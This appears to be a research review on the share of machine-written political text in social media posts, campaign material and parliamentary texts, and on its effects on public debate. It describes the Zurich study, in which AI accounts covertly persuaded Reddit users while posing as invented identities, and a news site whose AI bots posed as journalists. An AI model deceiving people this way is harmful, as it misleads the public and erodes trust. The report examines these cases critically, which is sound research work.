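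Reports based on company logs, like OpenAI's, are strong evidence that covert campaigns use language models, and of what they use them for, but they can't be used to estimate what share of political posts is machine-written. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and operators who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no logs with any company. A company also publishes only the campaigns it catches and chooses to describe, and it rarely has a reason to count the posts that ordinary users write with its models.

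### No estimates since 2024

The most recent studies still rely on old posts. Grimme's paper appeared in November 2026 but uses data from the 2024 election. For the 2026 midterms, Gueorguieva and colleagues measured candidates' own posts, and Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports spending on advertisements, but neither covers voters' posts.

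Part of the delay comes from ordinary academic publishing, but data have also become harder to get. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, a tool that has since shut down. Chen and colleagues could not rate accounts created after May 2023 for automation, because the rating tool depended on a data service that Twitter had discontinued.

Other languages have even less coverage. Macko and colleagues' multilingual samples end in early 2024, apart from the posts about the US election. Researchers could start a newer count with the classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained for messages in 17 languages, but they would first have to measure the classifiers' error rates on political posts in each language.

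Running the old detectors on new posts would not fill the gap, because a detector can miss most of the text from a newly released model, as Pangram's did with GPT-5.4. If Chen and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of human posts and now caught only 22% of machine-written ones, it would flag about 1.4% of a sample in which 4% of the posts were machine-written. It flagged the same share in 2024, when the estimate of machine-written posts, corrected for that false-positive rate, was 0.9%.

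## How much do politicians and campaigns post machine-written text?

Researchers have more recent figures for politicians than for the public. Pangram's detector flagged as machine-written 8.2% of the longer X posts that US candidates published in campaigns from 2023 to 2025, and the flagged share of British and Swedish parliamentary texts was still rising in spring 2026. Official texts are also easier to study because each appears under the name of a politician or office, and the archives go back to the years before ChatGPT, when practically every flag was a false positive.

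### Candidates' posts, websites and emails

Gueorguieva and colleagues listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor, but found usable text for only some of them. They ran version 3 of Pangram's detector on every sample of at least 70 tokens and combined the "AI" and "Mixed" labels in their count.

| Channel | Candidates with text | Samples | Average length in tokens | Flagged |
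|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 696 | 15,714 | 125 | 8.2% |
| Campaign websites | 6,511 | 12,206 | 536 | 7.5% |
| Emails | 289 | 2,076 | 662 | 3.7% |

The X figure is the least certain. Pangram performs best on passages of more than 100 words, and the average X post in the sample has about 94. Standard 280-character posts generally fall below the 70-token minimum, so the sample consists mostly of the long posts that X reserves for paying subscribers, and we can infer little from the figure about candidates' ordinary short posts. The posts come from 696 accounts, about 23 each, so a few heavy users of chatbots could shift the result. The "Mixed" label raised more false alarms than "AI" in tests on old admissions essays. The data begin in 2023, so there are no older posts for measuring false alarms.

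The 8.2% for candidates is six times the 1.37% of election posts on X that Chen and colleagues flagged, but this does not show that candidates use language models six times as much as the public. Chen and colleagues included short posts and did not use Pangram, the detector that produced the 8.2%. Spero's 2026 scan used Pangram and flagged 10.0% of X posts over 50 words by users of all kinds, so post length and the choice of detector could explain most of the gap. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare their results with a figure of 12% for the public's posts on X, but that is Chen and colleagues' figure for images.

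### A score for each campaign

To compare campaigns, Gueorguieva and colleagues calculate a score from 0 to 1 that they call magnitude. Pangram gives each text an assistance score $f_i$, from 0 for no help from a model to 1 for fully machine-written. The text part of the magnitude is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of tokens $w_i$ in each text:

$$M_{\text{text}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

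The image part is the fraction of a campaign's images that GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, classified as AI-generated. The overall magnitude is the average of the two parts, weighted by the number of texts and images.

Suppose a campaign has a 500-token web page with a score of 0.02, a 100-token post with a score of 1, and eight images, one of them flagged. The text part is (500 × 0.02 + 100 × 1)/600, or about 0.18, and the image part is 1/8, or 0.125. Images make up eight of the ten items, so the magnitude is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.125, or about 0.14.

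On X, images outnumber texts by 104,098 to 15,714, so magnitude there mostly measures images. The image detector is weak. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested it on 340 of Chen and colleagues' images, half of them labelled AI-generated, it wrongly flagged about 10% of the images labelled as real (5.2% of the whole set). It flagged 6.1% of the candidates' images, so false positives could account for all of those flags.

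Average magnitude rose in most types of race:

| Race | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| State senate | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| Mayor | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The increases from 2024 to 2025 in the first three rows are statistically significant. But the US House figure for 2025 covers only 12 candidates, all in special elections. State legislative seats were up in 44 states in 2024 but, apart from special elections, in only two in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect which states voted. The websites carry no dates, which biases the estimated rise downward. If a 2023 candidate had a chatbot rewrite their site in 2025, the study counts the new text under 2023.

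Incumbency was the strongest predictor of a candidate's detector score. After adjusting for party, funding, type of race and state law, incumbents scored an average of 0.014, or 20%, lower than challengers. Funding doesn't seem to explain the gap. One possible cause is that incumbents reuse web pages that staff wrote for earlier campaigns, before chatbots existed. Republicans scored 5% higher than Democrats, but detectors' errors can differ between parties by much more than that, so this gap is too small to interpret.

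### Disclosure and state laws

Candidates almost never disclosed that they had used AI. A search of the campaign websites for common AI terms, followed by a manual check, found one disclosure, that the site "contains content created with artificial intelligence". Gueorguieva and colleagues also found no label from the candidate or the platform on 505 X posts with flagged images, though some images may have been real photographs.

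Campaign finance reports add little to this evidence. In the dataset, 129 candidates reported paying for AI tools, mostly to contact voters and organise the campaign, although 16 paid for Grammarly and 14 for OpenAI's products. The detectors flagged nothing from about half of the 129. Candidates who use a free chatbot have no expense to report. They also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because in an experiment that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

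Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws on AI in election material. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain uses, and the other 24 require disclosure. Many of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Penalties range from none in Nevada to five years in prison for a repeat offence in Michigan. Most of the laws target deception. Oregon defines deception by comparing an altered image, audio recording or video with the original, so its definition cannot cover ordinary chatbot text.

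It would therefore be surprising if these laws had much effect on machine-written text, and the evidence for an effect is weak. In a simple comparison with candidates in states without a law, magnitude was 6% higher for candidates in states with disclosure laws and 15% higher for those in states with prohibitions. Gueorguieva and colleagues then compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for changes that affected every state. Across all offices, the difference was close to zero. For federal candidates, magnitude was 0.035 lower under a law (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.064).

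The federal result is doubtful. Average magnitude in US House races in 2024 was 0.062, so a drop of 0.035 would mean the laws cut AI use by more than half, although most do not cover ordinary campaign text. The before-and-after comparison also needs states that had federal candidates in more than one year, and only 18 of the federal candidates listed ran outside 2024. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

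### Parliamentary texts

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament, all from 2021 or later. They call both "motions", but a UK written statement is usually an announcement by a minister.

Each language has its own classifier, trained on 1,400 human-written texts from 2014 to 2020 and 1,400 machine-written counterparts. For each counterpart, a model summarised a human text, and then a model wrote a new text from the summary. The classifier adds up weights for every word and every pair of neighbouring words, so anyone can check why it flagged a text. For example, "UK" counts towards human writing and "United Kingdom" towards machine writing.

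The table shows the share of texts with at least one flagged paragraph and the share the classifier flagged when given the whole text at once. Swedish sessions run from September to June.

| UK year | At least one paragraph | Whole text | Swedish session | At least one paragraph | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | 0.1% | | | |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 2021–22 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2022–23 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
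| 2024 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2023–24 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 2024–25 | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 2.1% | 2025–26, to April | 9.4% | 6.5% |

The first row for each country is the baseline. Checking every paragraph produces more false positives than judging the whole text once. A UK statement has about 12 paragraphs on average, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of paragraphs would flag 2.4% of statements written entirely by people. After correcting for the baseline, and assuming the classifier missed nothing, the latest figures are 13.4% for the UK and 8.5% for Sweden.

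The correction assumes that the false-positive rate stayed the same, which is uncertain. The share of UK statements flagged rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. With roughly 770 statements a year, about 18 were flagged in 2021 and 27 in 2022, so chance could explain the rise. Britain also changed government in July 2024, and departments may write differently under the new ministers than they did from 2014 to 2020. The change of government would not explain why the rate nearly doubled in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only about 330 statements.

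Suvanto and colleagues may also have overestimated the growth, because they generated all their machine text with recent models and the classifier may recognise text from 2026 better than text from 2023. Even so, the Swedish whole-text rate rose from practically zero to 6.5%, which is hard to explain without language models. The Swedish classifier mostly flagged whole motions, while the UK classifier mostly flagged single paragraphs. Swedish members may be having chatbots write entire motions while British officials use them for passages, or the two classifiers may differ in sensitivity.

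Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the number of Swedish motions written with AI help at about 300 in the last session. A keyword search of the British and Swedish texts found no disclosure of AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international body of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines aren't binding.

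Spoken debates show a similar pattern. Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian version of an analysis by The Economist, reports that politicians composed about one in ten words of UK parliamentary debate with AI help. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, ran Pangram on 600 English-language extracts from the Welsh parliament. It flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT and 43 of the 300 later ones. Among the later extracts, it flagged 1% from 2024–25, 15% from early 2026 and 27% from after the 2026 election. The extracts are not a representative sample, and the election changed who was speaking, so the size of the last increase is uncertain.

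### Em dashes in Congress

Another measure of machine-written text is the number of em dashes without spaces around them. Chatbots often use these, while American press officers tend to follow Associated Press style, which puts a space on each side. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted unspaced em dashes in 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices.

The rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.22 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one such dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%. If only the use of language models had changed, then by the better minimum from the section on word frequencies, models would have helped write at least (24.8 − 13)/(100 − 13), or about 14%, of the 2025 releases.

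The rate began to climb in January 2025, when a new Congress and a new administration also took office and many offices hired new staff. Czuma therefore looked at the 224 offices that published releases in every year. Their rate also nearly doubled, from 0.103 in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025, so new members alone cannot explain the rise. It rose about 1.9-fold in both parties. But these offices may also have hired new staff, and Czuma could not separate the new staff's habits from the use of chatbots. The number of hyphens stayed stable, so software was probably not just converting hyphens into dashes.

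Czuma's study failed one of the checks in its preregistered plan. The analysis had to remove the datelines, such as "WASHINGTON —", that often open press releases. The plan allowed leftover datelines in at most 2% of releases, but about 5% had them. The main count would normally ignore the dashes in these datelines because they have spaces around them, and leaving out the first 120 characters of every release barely changed the result. Czuma still calls the finding exploratory. It is good evidence that congressional writing changed in 2025, but weaker evidence of how many releases a model helped write.

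*Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026), a report from the detector vendor Originality.ai, states that the company's detector flagged 8.4% of floor remarks over 100 words in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026 up to 17 August. The report gives no rate for the years before ChatGPT. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Pangram detector on the record from 2023 onwards and found that models had largely written about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of "extensions of remarks", the tributes and commentary that members submit in writing.

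### Speech-writers and chatbots

Staff write many of the politicians' posts and speeches that detectors class as human-written. They have written speeches for members of Congress for almost as long as Congress has existed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). People disagree about whether a chatbot's draft is any different from a staff member's.

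Allen, who has become less critical of the practice, notes that many Welsh members used to read out whatever a busy researcher had printed for them. He has not noticed speeches getting worse as chatbot use has grown. On this view, the politician is responsible for the words either way, and drafting with a model saves time. Smaller offices may gain the most. South Dakota's state senators have no full-time staff, and one of them, Amber Hulse, told reporters she uses AI for almost everything, including speeches.

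Critics say a speechwriter is accountable in ways that a chatbot is not. Congress can summon a human writer and an office can fire one, whereas chatbots come from companies that lawmakers regulate. Suvanto and colleagues add that a model can introduce falsehoods and social biases, and that its text may not reflect what the politician means. Allen also grants that writing forces politicians to think harder about a subject, though this argument applies equally to human ghostwriters.

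Limited evidence suggests that models change what a speech contains. Decker had Claude rate the political slant of texts in the congressional record. Within each party, machine-written texts were more socially progressive than human ones by about 30% of the gap between the parties, and referred to specific bills less often. He suspects the slant comes from the models' style and from which texts members choose to have AI write. He found no effect on the content of substantive bills.

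How closely someone checks the draft probably matters more than who or what wrote it. The office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of an amendment that still contained the chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded", so evidently no one had read it carefully. House rules forbid staff to let a chatbot finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone disciplined for breaking the AI rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office goes further, barring staff from generating "final products" such as floor speeches and carrying out unannounced checks. Other offices are moving in the opposite direction. One Democratic staffer described plans to give a model his boss's past statements so that it could write in the same voice. If that works, it may also make the text harder to detect, as fine-tuning on social media posts did in the Canadian study.

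## What does machine-written text do to public debate, including the debate about AI?

Some researchers have looked for effects of machine-written posts on the people who read and answer them by comparing a forum before and after ChatGPT's release, and others by running experiments on persuasion. A count of the posts does not measure these effects.

### Sharper positions, milder tone

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* uses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in r/politics. It measures how the writing changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, then subtracts the change after the same date in 2021 to remove anything that happens every winter.

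They scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on the phrases it used. In the 2021 record of Congress, for example, Democrats used "gun violence" more often and Republicans used "gas prices" more often. After ChatGPT's release, the comments of liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 further towards the liberal end, and those of conservative-leaning authors moved about as far towards the conservative end. Because most comments score near zero, even this small shift would take a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Over the same period, comments became slightly less toxic and less hostile.

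To find out whether chatbots were responsible, the researchers compared the 30% of comments that they had labelled "LLM-assisted" with the rest. They chose that share to sort the comments, not to estimate how many were LLM-assisted, and they got similar results when they labelled 10% or 50% instead. The labels were based on scores from OpenAI's 2019 detector, which gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human. That figure must be too low, because nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT.

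Replies labelled "LLM-assisted" moved further towards the position of the post they answered than other replies did. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever text they are given. Agreement makes people on the same side sound more partisan and opponents sound more moderate, though the effect between opponents was weaker. The way the researchers measured slant may explain part of the pattern, because the labelled replies were longer, and a long reply to a post about "gun violence" will probably repeat that phrase even if it disagrees with the post.

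Machine-written comments alone could hardly have caused the shift in slant. La Cava and colleagues' peak figure for r/politics is 1.28% of comments. If models wrote that share and people's own comments had not changed, each machine-written comment would have had to be about 0.23 more partisan than the comment it replaced (0.003/0.0128), nearly 80 times the average shift of 0.003. Even if models wrote 10% of comments, the difference would have had to be ten times the average shift.

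The milder tone is easier to explain. The average toxicity score was 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell by about 0.002. If 1.28% of comments were machine-written and scored zero for toxicity, the average would fall by 0.0022. But the researchers also found a decline among the comments they classed as human, and they suggest that polite machine text made people more polite. The end of the November 2022 midterm campaign could have had the same effect, since 2021 had no national election. To test whether other events had influenced their results, the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out earlier, for instance three weeks before its actual release, and found no rise in polarisation. Those tests concerned slant, so they do not rule out the end of the campaign as a cause of the milder tone.

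The best evidence that chatbots played a role is that the shift in slant was about four times larger among less active authors, whose comments also became longer and more predictable. The researchers caution that they measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed, and that their data end in March 2023.

### Can machine-written posts change minds?

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, argue that fears about AI and politics will probably prove exaggerated. Most people see little political news, and the paper expects that to remain true no matter how much of the news models write. Lasting changes in opinion are also hard to produce on a large scale. The paper expects AI to matter more for groups that previously lacked the staff to produce propaganda or monitor people, and in countries where the state can build its preferred narratives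 into the models.

Experiments suggest that text written by language models can change political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. In two of the experiments, some people only read a 200-word message by a model, which is the closest the study comes to a social media post. Messages by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and messages by GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

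Both sides can be right, because the experiments measured the effect on people who were paid to read attentively. If 100,000 people scroll past a machine-written post, and the 5% who read it in full move by 6.1 points, average opinion in the whole group moves by 0.3 points. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, as it did for conversations, 0.12 points remain. Most posts are also much shorter than the messages in the experiment. The average comment in the r/politics sample had 34 words.

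*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which AI covertly tried to persuade people for two months, with little effect. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that chatbots often outperformed television advertisements in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and in a second study published at the same time. But people have to choose to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, while they see advertisements without choosing to, so the effect per person is weak evidence of which would change more votes.

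Some studies measure persuasion less directly. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared arguments by a language model with online comments that had changed someone's opinion. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's argument was more likely to change the other person's view. They were guessing how someone else would react, and may have chosen the model's arguments because they liked its agreeable style. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could include only seven studies, which measured anything from changes in attitude to how effective a message seemed.

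Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just asking it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This suggests that the main danger of persuasive machine text to public debate may be a mass of plausible but unreliable claims, more than messages tailored to each reader's weaknesses.

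### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested machine-written persuasion on users of r/changemyview who did not know they were in an experiment. On this forum, one of those in La Cava and colleagues' study, users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

According to the draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote replies to 1,061 posts under three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's posting history. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, a model wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner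 before it was posted.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Models with personal information | 18.0% |
| Models without it | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 9.0% |
| People | 2.7% |

These rates are weak evidence that the models did far better than people. The researchers assigned posts at random to the three kinds of machine comment, but not to human comments. They skipped posts that required knowledge from after 2023, while people could reply to anything. They also compared the best of 16 machine drafts with all direct replies by people, including careless ones. Even so, the personalised version ranked above 99% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before.

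A larger problem is that the researchers left out every post that was later deleted, 583 of the 1,061. The rates would be biased if people who felt they had lost the argument were more likely, or less likely, than others to delete their posts. The remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas, assuming the three groups were of similar size. Counting all the deleted posts as failures would lower the models' combined rate from about 15% to 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, which would also fall if calculated the same way.

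A delta is also not proof of a lasting change of mind. People who post in this forum have asked for counterarguments, and nobody checked their opinions a month later. Forum members pointed out that the researchers could not be sure every poster was human.

The accounts invented identities, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which moderators had made public with Reddit's permission. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of a group under discussion. Two thirds contained at least one of these. Nearly all the comments claimed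 some kind of authority, while most human counterarguments in the forum do not. The experiment therefore cannot show whether users were persuaded by the models' reasoning or by the invented experiences.

The researchers argued that telling users about the study would have made it impossible, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university agreed that the project gave important insights and considered the risks minimal. But its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results, as Research Live's *Researchers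 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

The moderators had a strong reply to the claim that no other design was possible. They noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. Such a test cannot show how real posters would respond, but it deceives nobody. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group on online communities at Cornell University, pointed to a lasting harm, asking whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and whether the forum could do its job if they did not.

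### Accusations of "AI slop"

According to the Zurich researchers, nobody in the forum suspected their accounts. Elsewhere, people often accuse others of posting machine-written text. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) studied 25 million comments from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On both sites, the share of AI accusations that included an insulting label rose more than tenfold. Use of older words for fake opinion, such as "shill" and "astroturf", did not rise similarly, so the change was not just a general increase in suspicion. By the end of the period, "slop" accounted for 94% of the insulting labels.

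Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that people had accused of being machine-written with similar comments that nobody had accused. The features that statistically separate machine text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused. If accusers had been honestly trying to spot machine text, they should have accused people who write like chatbots more often. The researchers conclude that people mostly use the accusation to decide who belongs in a discussion, whether or not a machine wrote the text.

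This test covers only human comments that someone wrongly accused of being machine-written, so it cannot show how often people correctly accuse machine-written ones. Russell and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users can be good at recognising such text. Users of Hacker News may also differ from people arguing about politics. But *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that people can see human text as slop and don't see all machine text that way, so the word is a poor label for who wrote something.

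Where machine-written text is rare, even careful readers who accuse others of posting it will often be wrong, as detectors are. If models wrote 20 of 1,000 political comments, and readers spotted 80% of those and wrongly suspected 5% of the rest, they would correctly identify 16 machine-written comments and wrongly accuse 49 written by people. Someone who saw only the accusations might conclude that models wrote 6.5% of the comments, when the true share is 2%.

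False accusations of using AI can also harm debate. Someone whose careful argument is called "slop" has no good way to prove they wrote it, and others can dismiss the argument without answering it. Moderators may also mistake human posts for machine text. Boran (2026) describes a Cornell study in which 15 Reddit moderators, who together oversee more than 100 forums, reported that AI content was lowering the quality of posts, disrupting relations between members and making rules hard to enforce. These reports are the moderators' impressions and may reflect such mistakes.

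### Could machine text distort the debate about AI?

Language models may be writing some of the posts in online arguments about AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes how heated the debate has become. Opponents of AI call its supporters "AI bros" and its output "slop", and communities opposed to AI have grown quickly on Reddit. The study measures hostile language and protest, including tools that artists build to stop companies from training models on their work, but it does not measure who or what wrote the posts.

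The worry that machine text could distort this debate rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Officials, journalists and ordinary users treat posts as a sign of what the public thinks.
2. A language model can write many different posts at almost no cost, so a few people can pass for a crowd.
3. Companies and campaign groups on every side of the AI debate could gain from this.
4. Officials and journalists may therefore misjudge what the public wants from AI policy.

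**Do people read posts as public opinion?** Ordinary users seem to respond to them. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid Facebook to show about a million people posts they had not seen before, with two comments already attached. The comments had an effect, which was largest in conservative areas, where people engaged with the posts least. The researchers used real users' comments, so the experiment does not show that machine-written comments work equally well. It also tested only ordinary users. Officials, who receive polls and letters, may be less influenced by what they see online.

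Posts were a poor guide to public opinion before language models existed, because a minority of people write most of them. In the r/politics sample, 59% of authors showed no political slant, but they wrote only 18% of the comments. The gap is partly due to the method, which counts someone who posts once and uses no partisan phrase as neutral. But an official who treated the comments as a poll would have been misled even without machine-written text.

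A few machine-written posts can distort a small discussion, whatever their share of the whole platform. Suppose a town council asks residents online about a planned data centre and receives 280 genuine comments, half for and half against. A developer's consultant then adds 120 machine-written comments in favour. The council now sees 260 comments in favour and 140 against, so support appears to be 65% instead of 50%. The same 120 comments would be too few to notice among all the posts on a large platform.

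The Zurich experiment is evidence that this could work technically. Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 accounts in the released data, which posted about 46 comments each over four months. The Zurich researchers reported that no user asked whether a model was writing the comments. But an operator also needs accounts that look real and survive moderation, and a council can ask for names and addresses, which a language model cannot supply.

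A machine-written comment can also express a genuine opinion. If 120 residents each ask a chatbot to put their support for the data centre into words, the council still hears from 120 real supporters, but a detector would give the same result for their comments as for the ones the consultant invented. The machine-written share does not measure how many people the posts represent, which researchers need to know to judge whether a debate has been distorted.

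The clearest case of interested parties using machine-written text involves a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In early 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted a comment for the site on an AI bill in Tennessee. Tyler Johnston found no sign that Chen existed (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, 2026). Johnston also ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram's detector, which classed 69% as fully machine-written and 28% as partly so.

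The site's own code is stronger evidence than the detector. Johnston found an editing page with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed records of how each article was made. Resolving the problems that an automated reviewer had found in an article took a median of 44 seconds from start to finish. The site published 42 of the 94 articles even though the reviewer's overall verdict was that they needed revision. At least one real expert, a Harvard Business School professor, said publicly that he had given the site his thoughts.

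About 15% of the articles were about AI, and Johnston describes them as hostile to state regulation and to critics of the industry. He links the site to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The PAC has $125 million, mainly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its stated aim is to oppose state AI regulation and support pro-AI candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

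The link has several parts, and they differ in strength:

| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Acutus and the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs | The firm's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site, and an article quoted him. Several articles favoured the firm's clients. |
| Novus and the consulting firm Targeted Victory | Novus names Targeted Victory as a client on its website. |
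| Targeted Victory and Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. |

Nothing here shows that the super PAC paid for Acutus. A public relations firm can publish articles for one client without another client knowing, and Johnston prefaces his conclusion with "If I'm right". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the connections "not a smoking gun". Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, because his publication, Model Republic, belongs to The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies (Plagiarism Today, *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, 2026). The evidence that a machine wrote the articles is strong regardless of who paid for them, because anyone could check the site's code.

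Acutus imitated the press more than the public, and few people seem to have read it. It had four links on X, so its effect on opinion there was probably negligible. Its operators may have wanted other readers, since the site offered its articles free to other publishers and invited AI companies' crawlers to collect them. Johnston also says that an anonymous account on X has used AI-generated posts to make it look as though ordinary people opposed him and other critics of OpenAI. That would be closer to the scenario in the argument, but the accusation comes from an alleged target, who doesn't say how many posts there were.

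Older methods can also inflate apparent support. Johnston reports that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, says it has nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it recruited through paid ads. Those supporters may all be real people, and recruiting them this way doesn't require a language model.

Opponents of AI companies and data centres have the same motive to exaggerate their numbers. One investigation by a group that watches AI companies does not show how often the companies' critics do this, since such a group has little reason to look. Even if neither side ran a campaign, models might write a larger share of the pro-AI posts, because enthusiasts may routinely let a chatbot write for them, while people who despise "AI slop" are unlikely to post it.

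**Do officials and journalists misjudge opinion as a result?** There seems to be no documented case in which machine-written posts led an official to misread the public on AI. Officials could also make the opposite mistake. For example, a council that has read about fake comments might dismiss 140 genuine objections to a data centre as the work of bots. Miklian and Katsos found that people already make such accusations without good evidence, so this is a real possibility. Representative polls would protect against both mistakes, though few towns pay for a poll on a single building.

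The argument is therefore plausible but incomplete. Easily produced text can look like the work of many people in a small discussion, and at least one interested party has published machine-written advocacy about AI. The claim that this has changed anyone's view of public opinion is the weakest part of the argument.

### Slants in the models' own answers

Machine text can tilt the debate about AI even without a campaign. If a model's answers slightly favour one side, thousands of people who ask it for a post or an explanation may repeat that bias without meaning to. The companies that train the models also have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI.

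Researchers have found other kinds of political slant in language models. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite evidence that models' views tend to resemble those of their developers' countries, and that the choice of training data affects their political answers. They also argue that companies make deliberate choices about how their models handle politics. Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" in Claude, OpenAI aims for objectivity, and Google at first restricted what Gemini would say about elections. A company could make similar choices about how its models answer questions about AI regulation.

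A single test might miss such a slant, because models' answers change over time. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion, but its refusal rate was back to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler caution that such data cannot prove why the answers changed. Noticing that a model had become more evasive about data centres during a vote on them would also take regular testing.

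No study seems to have measured the slant of models' answers on AI policy, but the design of *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes close. In that study, Americans discussed a policy proposal with a randomly chosen model, and six of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots should deal with people. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in deliberative polls, in which a representative group of people receives balanced information and discusses an issue. The study had more than 4,000 participants and the polls had 2,460, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*. If a company's model moved people towards lighter rules for chatbots and deliberation moved people towards stricter ones, that would be evidence of a slant in the company's favour. The design needs a control group, as the researchers note, because using a chatbot can itself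 teach people something about AI.

### Measuring the share of posts about AI

There also seems to be no published estimate of how many posts about AI are machine-written, and figures for other subjects are a poor substitute. Sun and colleagues found the most machine text on Medium in articles about technology, which suggests a high share, but the hostility of AI's opponents to "slop" suggests a low share in their posts.

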